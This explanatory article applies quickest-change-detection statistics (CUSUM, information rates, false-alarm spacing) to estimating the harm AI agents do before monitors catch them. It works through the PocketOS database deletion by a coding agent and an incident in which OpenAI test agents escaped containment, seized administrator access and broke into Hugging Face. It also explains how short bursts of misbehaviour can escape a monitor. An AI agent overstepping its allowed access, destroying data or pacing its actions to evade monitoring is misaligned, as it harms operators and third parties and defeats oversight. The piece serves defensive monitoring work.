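# Harm done between the start of an AI agent's misbehaviour and its detection

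## The quantities and the basic calculation

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and spending money. Most of these actions are what the operator wanted, but an agent can go wrong partway through a job because it misreads its instructions or because an attacker has planted new ones in a web page it visits. Operators guard against this with monitors, which are programs or people that watch the agent's actions and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. A monitor needs time to become confident enough to raise an alarm, and whoever receives the alarm needs time to act on it. The quantity to calculate is how much damage the agent does before someone stops it.

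Statisticians studied a similar problem, called quickest change detection, long before AI agents existed. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes a decision maker who observes a process whose statistics change at an unknown time, and who wants to notice the change soon without raising too many false alarms. The field began in factories. In 1954, the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM, its best-known procedure, and treated the delay before a correction as a measure of the scrap produced in the meantime. The problem is much the same for AI agents, with deleted files or leaked records in place of scrap.

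### From onset to stop

*Onset* is the first action at which the agent's behaviour has changed from acceptable to harmful. The *alarm* is the moment a monitor signals that behaviour has changed. *Detection delay* is the time from onset to alarm, measured in actions or minutes. *Response time* runs from the alarm to the point at which the agent can do no more harm. It includes the time for someone to read the alarm and cut off the agent's access, or for a program to do so automatically, and for any commands already under way to finish. Estimating a typical response time requires records of real incidents. *Total lag* is the sum of detection delay and response time.

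The *harm rate* is the damage the agent does per action, or per unit of time, after onset. *Accumulated harm* is all the damage it does during the total lag. If the harm rate stays constant, then

accumulated harm = harm rate × (detection delay + response time)

The formula is simple, and nearly all the work is in finding reliable values for its inputs. Detection delay is the most difficult input because it depends partly on how much evidence we choose to require before the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm at every action would have no delay, but it would be useless. A figure for delay therefore means little without the *false-alarm spacing*, γ, which is the average number of actions between false alarms while the agent behaves well. Statisticians call this the average run length, and *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) also uses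 its reciprocal, the false-alarm rate.

Tests of monitors for AI agents have mostly ignored delay. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier safety benchmarks give one verdict per finished run, so a monitor that flags step 4 of 20 gets the same score as one that flags step 20. The StepShield benchmark marks the first rogue step in each run, which is the onset, and counts the steps from there to the first flag. One guardrail with 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of the rogue runs. Of the rogue runs it flagged, only 23% got their first flag on the rogue step or within the three steps after it, whereas random timing would give 24%. In most of the others, the first flag came before the agent went rogue. Language models wrote these runs from templates of real incidents, and the runs average fewer than 13 steps, so the percentages may not carry over to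 production logs, but the objection to accuracy as a measure doesn't depend on them.

These measurements need adjusting before they can be used in a harm estimate. Felicia and colleagues report an average gap that counts a premature flag as a negative delay, so a monitor that often flags too early can look fast. Quickest change detection instead keeps false alarms out of the delay and accounts for them in γ. The average also leaves out the runs that the monitor missed, where the harm continued to the end of the run. The benchmark records a gap of zero when the flag falls on the first rogue step. A harm estimate should count that step as one action, since the agent has already taken it, unless the monitor reads each action before it takes effect.

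### How a score becomes evidence

Suppose the monitor gives every action a suspicion score x. High scores are more common after onset, but good behaviour produces some high scores too, and bad behaviour produces some low ones. Write f₀ for the probability density of scores before onset and f₁ for the density after it. The evidence in a single score is the *log-likelihood ratio*,

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

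with the natural logarithm. It is positive when the score is more typical of a misbehaving agent and negative when it is more typical of a well-behaved one. Taking the logarithm lets the monitor add. The likelihood ratio of ten independent scores is the product of ten ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of ten terms.

The simplest useful case has scores that follow a normal distribution with variance 1 throughout, with mean 0 before onset and mean μ after it. The ratio then works out to

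ℓ(x) = μx − μ²/2

With μ = 1 this is x − 0.5. A score of 2 contributes 1.5 units of evidence, so it is about four and a half times as likely to come from an agent that has gone wrong as from one that has not (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). A score of 0 contributes −0.5. A score of 0.5 contributes 0, because it is halfway between the two means, where the two bell curves cross.

How much evidence does an average harmful action supply? The answer is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of f₁ from f₀:

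D(f₁‖f₀) = ∫ f₁(x) log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ) dx

The divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio over all possible scores, with each score weighted by how often it occurs after onset. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, in which case no monitor using these scores could tell them apart. It is also called the *information rate*, I, because it measures how fast the monitor accumulates evidence that something is wrong. For the normal case it equals μ²/2, so each harmful action supplies half a unit on average at μ = 1 and an eighth of a unit at μ = 0.5.

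Before onset, ℓ(x) has a negative mean, −D(f₀‖f₁). This divergence generally differs from D(f₁‖f₀), the mean after onset. The two are equal, at μ²/2, when only the mean of a normal distribution shifts. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) gives formulas for a normal distribution whose mean and variance both change, which show that the divergences differ if the scores also become more variable after onset.

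### CUSUM on ten scores

The evidence drifts down before onset and up after it, and CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) looks for the turn. It keeps a running sum W that starts at zero. At each action it adds the new evidence, and if the result is negative it puts the sum back to zero:

W(n) = max( 0, W(n−1) + ℓ(x(n)) )

When W reaches a threshold h, the monitor raises the alarm. That is the whole procedure.

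Here it is on ten invented scores, with μ = 1, a threshold of 3, and onset at action 6.

| Action | Score x | Evidence x − 0.5 | Sum W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 6 (onset) | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.9 | +1.4 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 (alarm) | 2.1 | +1.6 | 3.9 |

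Action 3 is harmless but scores 1.2, higher than the 0.8 for action 9, which is harmful. Individual scores therefore can't reliably separate harmful actions from harmless ones. But the high score at action 3 is isolated, and the sum falls after it, whereas high scores keep coming from action 6 onward. The alarm sounds at action 10, after five harmful actions.

The reset to zero prevents an agent's past good behaviour from delaying detection. Without it, the running total of the evidence would have fallen to −2.6 by action 5 and risen only to 1.3 by action 10, well short of the threshold. The longer the agent had behaved well, the longer it could then have misbehaved undetected. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university course slides, also uses the action just after the last zero as an estimate of when the change happened. In the table that is action 6, which is correct,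 so the people who clean up would know where to start looking.

A threshold of 3 keeps the table short but is too low for practical monitoring. For scores of this kind, Bourazas lists a false alarm about every 100 actions at a threshold of 2.85 and every 200 at 3.5, so a busy agent would trigger several false alarms a day.

### The running example

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. As above, its scores are normal with variance 1, and their mean moves from 0 to μ at onset. After onset, each action does $1,000 × μ of harm. The operator will tolerate one false alarm every ten days, so γ = 10,000 actions.

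Two long-established formulas then give the rest. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, set them out for an idealised case in which evidence arrives as a continuous stream. The stream is a Brownian motion, a path of pure random jitter, which acquires a steady upward drift μ at onset. One unit of time corresponds to one action. For a CUSUM with threshold h,

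false-alarm spacing γ = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

detection delay = (2/μ²)(e^−h + h − 1)

The factor 2/μ² in both formulas is 1/I, where I is the information rate. In the second formula, e^−h is negligible for any sensible threshold, so the delay is roughly (h − 1)/I. This is shorter than h/I, the evidence required divided by the evidence per action, because the sum is reset whenever it would fall below zero. The falls this prevents would have removed one unit of evidence on average.

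Raising the threshold h by one unit multiplies the spacing between false alarms by about 2.7, but at μ = 1 it adds only two actions to the detection delay. Without this difference, no monitor could combine rare false alarms with a short detection delay.

With μ = 1 the operator needs e^h − h − 1 = 5,000, which gives h ≈ 8.5. The delay is then 2 × 7.5, or about 15 actions, and the accumulated harm is about $15,000. A monitor that judges each action on its own, with the same false-alarm spacing, would have to ignore every score below 3.7. About one harmful action in 300 scores above that threshold, so the delay would be about 300 actions and the harm about $300,000.

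The $15,000 assumes that the agent stops as soon as the alarm sounds. If the agent works evenly round the clock, 15 actions take about 22 minutes, and every hour of response time adds another 42 actions and $42,000. A one-hour response therefore nearly quadruples the damage, and a better monitor could prevent at most the first $15,000.

Real agents act in separate steps, so both formulas are only approximations for them. As Ramtin and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper, no exact closed formula exists for that case in general. A continuous stream touches the threshold exactly, but a sum that grows in steps can overshoot it, as when a sum of 8 gains 1.5 and lands well past the threshold. The usual approximations for separate observations ignore this overshoot. They have the same form as the two formulas above, but replace μ²/2 with D(f₀‖f₁) for false alarms and with D(f₁‖f₀) for the delay,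 so they can also be used for scores that are not normal.

*Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) solves the running example numerically, with a normal score, a shift from 0 to 1, and γ = 10,000. It gives a threshold of 7.36 and an average delay of 14.83 actions. The continuous formula is therefore off by more than one unit on the threshold but only a fifth of an action on the delay, so a delay of 15 actions is accurate enough for estimating harm.

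The difference does matter when setting a real monitor. An operator who entered 8.5 into software that handles separate actions would get a false alarm about every 32,000 actions instead of every 10,000, and would wait about 17 actions for a true alarm. Bourazas gives a simple correction from the statistician David Siegmund, which adds 1.166 to the actual threshold before using the false-alarm formula. (That is for μ = 1; in units of log-likelihood the correction is 1.166 × μ.) Subtracting 1.166 from 8.52 gives 7.35, almost exactly the numerical answer.

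The delay of 15 actions is a worst case in one sense, because it assumes that the sum is at zero when the agent goes wrong. Veeravalli and Banerjee prove that no other starting point gives a longer average delay, since any positive sum left over from earlier noise gives the monitor a head start. The head start is small: when onset comes late, after many false alarms and restarts, Moustakides and colleagues find an average delay of 14.31 actions, half an action less. Chance matters far more than the starting point. Fifteen is an average, and in a single incident the alarm may well come after eight actions or after thirty, so an expected loss of $15,000 does not ensure that the actual loss stays within $20,000.

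### Where the example is too kind

The calculation assumes that the scores are independent. But an agent that spends fifty actions on one unusual file will probably produce fifty similar scores, and CUSUM adds them up as if each were new evidence. This can make false alarms much more frequent. Bourazas takes a chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations and lets each observation carry over half of the previous one's deviation from the mean. False alarms then come every 38 observations. The standard remedy is to model the dependence from records of good behaviour and run CUSUM on the model's prediction errors.

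To compute ℓ(x), the monitor needs f₁, the distribution of scores from an agent that has gone wrong, and operators rarely have it in advance. If they guess and the real change is smaller than the guess, detection takes longer. With a false-alarm spacing of 200, a CUSUM built for a shift of 1 takes about 7 actions to catch a shift of that size and about 56 to catch a shift of 0.25. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe procedures that estimate the size of the shift as the scores come in. These procedures can't use the one-line recursion and generally have to store past scores, but the trade-off is probably worthwhile.

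The example also assumes that the agent starts misbehaving once and continues until somebody stops it, so the sum is certain to reach the threshold eventually. An agent that does harm for five actions and then returns to normal work may never trigger the alarm, because the sum rises by about two and a half units and then falls again. The detection delay of 15 actions does not apply in that case.

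The assumption most open to doubt is that more harmful behaviour is easier to detect. In the example, both the harm per action and the shift in the scores are proportional to μ, so an agent that does twice the damage per action also shifts the scores twice as much. The assumption has precedent. In their 2025 paper, Ramtin and colleagues define damage as the drift multiplied by the average delay, and the 2026 paper allows any harm rate that increases with the divergence between good and bad behaviour. The assumption suits misbehaviour that varies in amount, such as copying more records than the task requires or running up a larger computing bill, much better than it suits a single destructive command. A command that deletes the production database can look almost the same as one that deletes a test copy, so it can do serious harm even with a suspicion score near zero.

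## Estimating how fast harm grows and how long it runs

The *harm curve*, H(t), gives the damage done by time t after onset, so an incident with total lag L does H(L) of damage. In the running example the curve is a straight line that rises by $1,000 with every action. Other kinds of misbehaviour give curves that bend or jump, and multiplying a harm rate by the total lag doesn't work for them. Deleting a database, for example, causes the whole loss with one command, and the loss is no larger if the agent keeps running for another hour. The shape of the curve determines how much harm a faster alarm prevents.

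### Four shapes of harm

*Steady harm* grows at a constant rate. The simplest case is an agent that keeps buying something nobody needs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, described an agent that wasted $1,000 in tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Steady harm is the easiest kind to estimate because the bill shows the rate directly. If the agent spends at a constant rate, detecting the problem in half the time halves the loss.

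*Compounding harm* starts slowly and speeds up, because each thing the agent gains helps it gain the next. An agent that steals one password may use it to open a server that holds ten more, which may open other servers. An operator who measures the rate of harm early in such an incident and assumes it will stay constant will underestimate the total.

*Harm done in one act* reaches its full size at once. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had wiped the database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. The agent in the running example acts once every 86 seconds, so the data would be gone long before its next action gave the monitor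 more evidence.

The expected loss from this kind of harm depends on how often the agent takes the destructive action and how much each one costs, not on the detection lag. Suppose each action by the agent in the running example has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping a database worth $500,000. At 365,000 actions a year, the expected loss is about $180,000 a year. Only a limit or delay on the action itself can reduce that loss, because a monitor that reads actions after they take effect would detect the deletion too late.

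*Reversible harm* goes on after the agent has stopped, until somebody repairs it. PocketOS is an example of this too. As TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, which left the company rebuilding records by hand. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped to restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. Even so, the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents that also lists significant data loss. A simple formula for such cases is

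accumulated harm = cost of repair + cost per hour of outage × (total lag + repair time)

Repair took nearly all of the 30 hours at PocketOS. A faster alarm would have saved very little of that time, but a backup stored elsewhere might have saved most of it. Other losses can't be repaired. For example, a company can't recall a private file that somebody has copied, the way it can cancel a stolen password.

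### Why an average delay misleads when harm compounds

Suppose the harm rate starts at r dollars per action and grows by a factor of e^α with each action. Adding up the harm over a lag of L actions gives

H(L) = (r/α)(e^(αL) − 1)

The harm rate doubles every 0.69/α actions. At α = 0.069, for instance, it doubles every ten.

*Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay* (Poor, 1998) applies this kind of growth to quickest change detection. Earlier theory made the penalty proportional to the length of the delay. Poor made it grow exponentially and looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case penalty among those that keep the average time between false alarms above a set minimum. Depending on the circumstances, the penalty under CUSUM can exceed the penalty under the best rule by an arbitrarily large factor.

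The problem arises because delays vary around their average of 15 actions. If harm grows steadily, this variation doesn't affect the expected loss, because a delay ten actions shorter than average prevents as much harm as a delay ten actions longer adds. If harm compounds, the longer delay adds far more harm than the shorter one prevents.

The continuous version of the running example is simple enough to show by how much. With μ = 1, a threshold of h = 8.52 and s = √(1 − 8α), the average of e^(αD) over all possible detection delays D is

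2s / [ (1 + s) e^(−(1−s)h/2) − (1 − s) e^(−(1+s)h/2) ]

If 8α is greater than 1, s is imaginary, but the expression is still real. Subtracting 1 from it and multiplying by r/α gives the expected harm. The table assumes that harm starts at $1,000 per action in every case and that the agent stops as soon as the alarm sounds.

| Harm rate doubles every | Harm if the delay were always 15 actions | Expected harm |
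|---|---|---|
| (never) | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 10 actions | $26,000 | $33,000 |
| 6 actions | $40,000 | $78,000 |
| 5 actions | $50,000 | $155,000 |
| 4 actions | $72,000 | no finite value |

The surprising result in the last row follows from how the delays are distributed. After a long wait, the chance that the monitor still hasn't raised an alarm halves about every four actions. If the harm doubles faster than that, each further stretch of waiting adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total grows without limit. Real losses do have a limit, because the agent eventually runs out of things to steal or break. The expected loss in the last row therefore depends mostly on that limit, and the average delay of 15 actions is almost no help in estimating it.

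A better rule for compounding harm has to give more weight to the possibility that the trouble started a while ago. *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000) derives such a rule for evidence that arrives as a continuous stream. The rule minimises the probability of a false alarm plus the average of c × (e^(α × delay) − 1) over all outcomes, where c sets how heavily delay counts. It multiplies the odds that the change happened at each possible moment by e^(α × time since then), adds up the results, and raises the alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A suspicion that the agent went wrong an hour ago therefore counts for more than an equally strong suspicion that it went wrong just now.

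Beibel also shows that the exponential penalty for delay approaches the ordinary linear one as α shrinks towards zero, if c grows to match. An operator with slowly compounding harm therefore loses little by using the simpler theory. The exponential rule needs a value for α before the incident and a guess at how often agents go wrong, and few operators have either. An easier precaution is to keep CUSUM but judge it by the expected harm, or by the harm at a delay that only one incident in twenty exceeds, instead of by the average delay.

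### Where the time goes

Total lag has five parts, and different people are usually responsible for them. *Logging* is the time before a record of the action reaches the monitor. *Scoring* is the time the monitor takes to give the action a suspicion score. *Gathering evidence* is the wait for enough suspicious actions to push the total score over the threshold. These three make up the detection delay. The response time consists of *triage*, in which someone decides whether the alarm is real, and *stopping* the agent.

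The detection delay in the running example covers only the time spent gathering evidence. Logging and scoring usually add more delay. If the logs arrive in batches every ten minutes, the alarm comes five minutes late on average, and the agent takes another three or four actions in that time. But the one-hour response still accounts for by far the most harm. Cutting it to half an hour would save about $21,000, more than a perfect detector could.

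A slow response is even more costly when harm compounds, because the delay comes last, when the harm rate is highest. If the harm rate doubles every ten actions, an hour's delay in responding raises the expected loss from $33,000 to about $840,000. At a constant harm rate, the same delay costs $57,000.

Average response times need the same care as average delays. Suppose a team stops an agent within 20 minutes during a 40-hour working week and within eight hours at any other time. Most of the week falls outside working hours, so the average response to an alarm at a random moment is 6.2 hours, even though the team may think of its response time as 20 minutes. In 6.2 hours the agent takes about 257 actions and does $257,000 of harm. Drills on weekday mornings would miss nearly all of this delay.

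### A measured case: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test but had meant to keep the agents off the internet. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's later technical report gives times to the minute for many of the events, so the lag before detection can be measured.

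On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to an internal server that OpenAI used to supply software packages. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to the run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until the server failed late on July 4. OpenAI then found the compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the public internet shortly after midnight (UTC) on July 8.

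The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on July 11, and ran their first command there at 16:07. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the worker programs that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access that day. OpenAI's next relevant alert, at 12:03 on July 19, concerned activity inside its own systems. The following day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they had been investigating the same agents.

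If June 26 is the onset, the detection delay was at most 28 hours. The long delay came in triage, when people looked at a real alarm and decided to let the run continue. A more sensitive monitor would not have shortened it. To include such decisions in an estimate, an operator needs the share of true alarms that responders wrongly dismiss. In the running example, if they dismiss half of them and the monitor starts again from zero each time, the average total lag doubles from 57 actions to 114. Even that is optimistic because it treats the decisions as independent, and someone who has judged an alert harmless will probably judge the next similar alert the same way.

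The July 19 alert gives a cleaner measurement of response time. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, the agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems. According to the timeline, they read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, took full control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. In the running example, a response of that length would allow about 232 actions, which would cost $232,000.

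OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. If the teams who are paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The two targets add up to an hour, the same as the response time in the running example. On July 19, a one-hour response would have stopped the runs at about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. Records of how long staff actually take would be better evidence than these targets.

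Hugging Face had trouble at the same stage. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an Italian technology firm, reports that several layers of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or put them together in time. The break-in ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists, among other repairs, a change to alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

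Harm can also resume after it has been stopped. The July 5 shutdown closed one route, but the agents found another within a day of the evaluations resuming. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model recovered key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Response time ends only when the agent can do no more harm, so it continues while a stolen key still works, even if the agent that stole it is no longer running.

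### What an earlier stop would have prevented

Hugging Face's investigators recovered 17,613 of the agents' actions, according to the replay accompanying Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The daily counts, as noze lists them, are 3,779 on July 9, 1,135 on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Subtracting the running total at the end of a day from 17,613 gives the number of recovered actions that stopping the agents then would have prevented.

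| Agents stopped at the end of | Actions prevented | Share of total | Later events at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 13,834 | 79% | the whole break-in |
| July 10 | 12,699 | 72% | the whole break-in |
| July 11 | 5,022 | 29% | copying of private benchmark files and source code |
| July 12 | 1,130 | 6% | copying of four code repositories |

A stop on June 27 might have prevented all 17,613. That is an upper limit, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to stop the first run, understand what the agents had done and change the later tests. It did only part of this on July 5.

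OpenAI says the monitoring it has now deployed, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. Stopping the run then would fall between the top two rows of the table. But the company built out this monitoring with the incident in mind, so catching that incident is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. The page also would have prevented no harm if the person on call had again decided to let the run continue.

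The table also shows that on July 11 the agents took 320 recorded actions an hour, nearly eight times the pace of the running example. The count halved on July 12, though detection had little to do with the drop. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early that day, for reasons the investigators could not establish. If the runs had lasted longer, the same detection lag might have allowed much more harm.

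Counting actions is a poor way to measure the harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the company's account, that most of the actions failed. One of the investigators told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Failed attempts still do some harm, because investigators have to sift through them, but far less than a successful theft.

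The few actions that succeeded varied greatly in importance. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face's controls denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, while one secret object that the agents reached contained 136 keys. The agents took only 6% of their actions on the last day, but they copied the source code in its first hour. Judged by the number of actions prevented, stopping them at midnight would have seemed to achieve almost nothing, but it would have kept that code private.

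The counts also depend on which logs survive and on what the investigators treat as one action. Hugging Face grouped the 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters. METR, looking at the same agents from OpenAI's side, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. A harm rate per action is meaningful only if the monitor counts actions the same way the investigators did.

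A better harm curve would plot the estimated cost of each confirmed consequence at the time it happened. For Hugging Face, the consequences would include replacing the stolen credentials, rebuilding the affected servers and losing the secrecy of four code repositories. Customers lost less than the scale of the break-in might suggest. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test. The cost estimates would be rough, but more useful here than an exact count of commands, most of which failed.

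The same records give a rough growth rate. The agents went from one worker program to 41 in at most 46 hours, between their first command on July 11 and the last recovered action on July 13. Dividing the natural logarithm of 41 by 46 gives α ≈ 0.08 per hour, or a doubling every 8.6 hours or faster. Two points can't show that the growth was exponential, and OpenAI's account suggests that it came in jumps, as when one stolen credential gave access to a whole cluster of machines, but the estimate is still useful for planning. At that growth rate, the harm done per hour rises by about 8% during a one-hour response and more than 100-fold if the agents are left alone for a 60-hour weekend, provided there is that much left to take.

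### How the lag changes with the onset

One calculation so far has used June 26 as the onset, and another has used July 11. Other dates are also defensible, and the choice of onset changes the lag by a factor of more than 20. The table gives the time from each possible onset to the last recovered action, at 14:14 on July 13, and to OpenAI's alert, at 12:03 on July 19. All times are UTC.

| Event taken as the onset | Days to last recovered action | Days to OpenAI's July 19 alert |
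|---|---|---|
| Agents first use the package server to reach the internet (May 26, 18:24) | 47.8 | 53.7 |
| Agents gain administrator access to the package server (June 26, 20:15) | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Agents reach the internet after OpenAI rebuilds the server (July 8, 00:06) | 5.6 | 11.5 |
| First action that Hugging Face recovered (July 9, 02:28) | 4.5 | 10.4 |
| Confidential data first leaves Hugging Face's systems (July 11, 04:38) | 2.4 | 8.3 |
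| First command on Hugging Face's systems (July 11, 16:07) | 1.9 | 7.8 |

The right start date depends on whose loss the estimate measures. Hugging Face lost nothing confidential from its production systems before July 11, so its harm curve starts on that date. OpenAI had lost control of its agents by June 26 at the latest, and perhaps a month earlier, when one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission.

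The harm rate and the lag have to use the same onset. Dividing Hugging Face's loss by the 2.4 days of the break-in, then multiplying by the 22.7 days from the June compromise to the July alert, would give more than nine times the actual loss. The end point matters just as much. Hugging Face had ended the break-in six days before OpenAI's alert, so the extra time did it little further harm, but ending the break-in there did not protect OpenAI's own systems.

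People may agree on an event but disagree about when it happened. According to noze's account of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents had full control of an outside machine, which they used as a base, from 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI dates its first confirmation of such control to 11:34. The difference is minor for a lag of several days, but it would ruin an operator's estimate of a 22-minute delay.

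### Detection and notification

An operator may know about an incident long before the people it affects do. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and learned of OpenAI's involvement on July 20. It had detected the intrusion itself, so in the meantime it could replace credentials and rebuild servers, which a victim unaware of an intrusion can't do.

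Suppose an operator discovers in June that its agent has copied records from another organisation's systems, but doesn't tell that organisation until September. The detection delay ends in June, because the operator knows by then.

Whether the harm estimate should include the time before the victim is notified depends on what the victim could have done in that time. If the agent has stopped and left nothing usable behind, late notice adds little direct harm, though it may greatly reduce trust in the operator. If stolen passwords or records are still in circulation, harm can continue until the victim learns of the theft and acts, so the estimate has to include the time up to that point.

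## Measuring how quickly a monitor gathers evidence

An operator can estimate the detection delay before any incident, using records of good and bad behaviour. The operator chooses one input to the estimate, the false-alarm spacing γ, but has to measure the other, the information rate I, which is the average evidence of misbehaviour in each harmful action.

### From labelled records to a delay

Records of good behaviour can come from ordinary work that somebody has checked. Records of bad behaviour can come from past incidents or staged tests, and someone has to mark the onset of misbehaviour in each. The operator then runs the monitor over every record and separates the scores for good actions from the scores for actions after onset.

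Suppose a monitor scores actions from 0 to 100, with harmless actions averaging 20 and harmful ones 30, and a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The averages are one standard deviation apart, so μ = 1 and I = μ²/2 = 0.5, as in the running example, and the delay is 15 actions. The table shows the same calculation for other monitors, with γ = 10,000 and normally distributed scores. AUROC, a common measure of a monitor's accuracy, is the chance that a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one.

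| Shift in average score, μ | AUROC | Information rate, I | Detection delay (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.125 | 49 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 1.125 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2 | 4.5 |

Many monitors only output yes or no. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of harmful actions and 1% of good ones. A flag then adds log(0.6/0.01) ≈ 4.1 units of evidence, and an unflagged action subtracts 0.9, so the average evidence per harmful action is I = 0.6 × 4.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 ≈ 2.1. Raising an alarm at every flag would give a false alarm every 100 good actions on average. Waiting for two flags in a row would reduce this to one every 10,000 or so, and the average detection delay would be 4.4 actions.

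For any other kind of score, Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, gives a general recipe. First subtract a constant from the score, so that the result, Y, averages below zero on good actions and above zero after onset. Then find the positive number ω for which the average of e^(ωY) over good actions is exactly 1. The information rate and the delay are

I = ω × (average of Y after onset)

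detection delay ≈ log(γ) / I

If Y is the exact log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Itkin proves that any differently shaped score has a lower rate, so it wastes some of the evidence. The delay formula is rougher than the one used for the table, and gives 18 actions instead of 15 in the running example.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. With 50 independent harmful actions, an estimate of μ = 1 has a margin of error of about 0.28, so the delay could be anywhere from 10 to 26 actions. Fifty actions from a single incident give a less precise estimate, because they tend to resemble one another.

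### Why accuracy on whole transcripts is not enough

Two monitors can both sort every transcript correctly but work at very different speeds. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) simulated agents that first changed their mix of permitted actions and only later began taking prohibited ones. One monitor tracked the whole mix of actions, and the other checked only for prohibited ones. Both separated the drifting runs from the clean ones perfectly, but the first gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation and the second gave 12. The simulation had a built-in early warning sign, which a real agent may not show.

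A transcript label usually records only whether the run failed, not when the agent started to go wrong. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that detects coding agents stuck in loops. It flagged 95.5% of the failed runs and intervened, on average, 32% of the way through. Because that figure is measured from the start of the run, it doesn't show how quickly the monitor detected the failure. The alarm was slow if the agent went wrong at the beginning, but if the agent went wrong only near the end, it was a false alarm in a run that later failed. The reported lift of 1.02 also means that a flagged run was barely more likely to fail than an average one.

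False-alarm rates per check are just as hard to convert into rates for whole runs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check has a 40% chance of at least one in ten independent checks, and 64% in twenty. Real checks are seldom independent. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found that flags cluster within particular runs, so the rate per check isn't enough to work out how many runs an automatic stop would interrupt.

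The best all-round monitor in the StepShield benchmark, a language model that judges each step before the agent carries it out, caught 95% of rogue runs. Felicia and colleagues report that 89% of those catches came on the first rogue step or within the next three. The monitor also flagged 5.6% of clean runs. At about 13 steps a run, that is a false alarm roughly every 220 actions, or four or five a day for the agent in the running example. That agent's operator will accept only one every ten days. Meeting that limit would require a stricter threshold, which would delay detection, but the benchmark doesn't report by how much.

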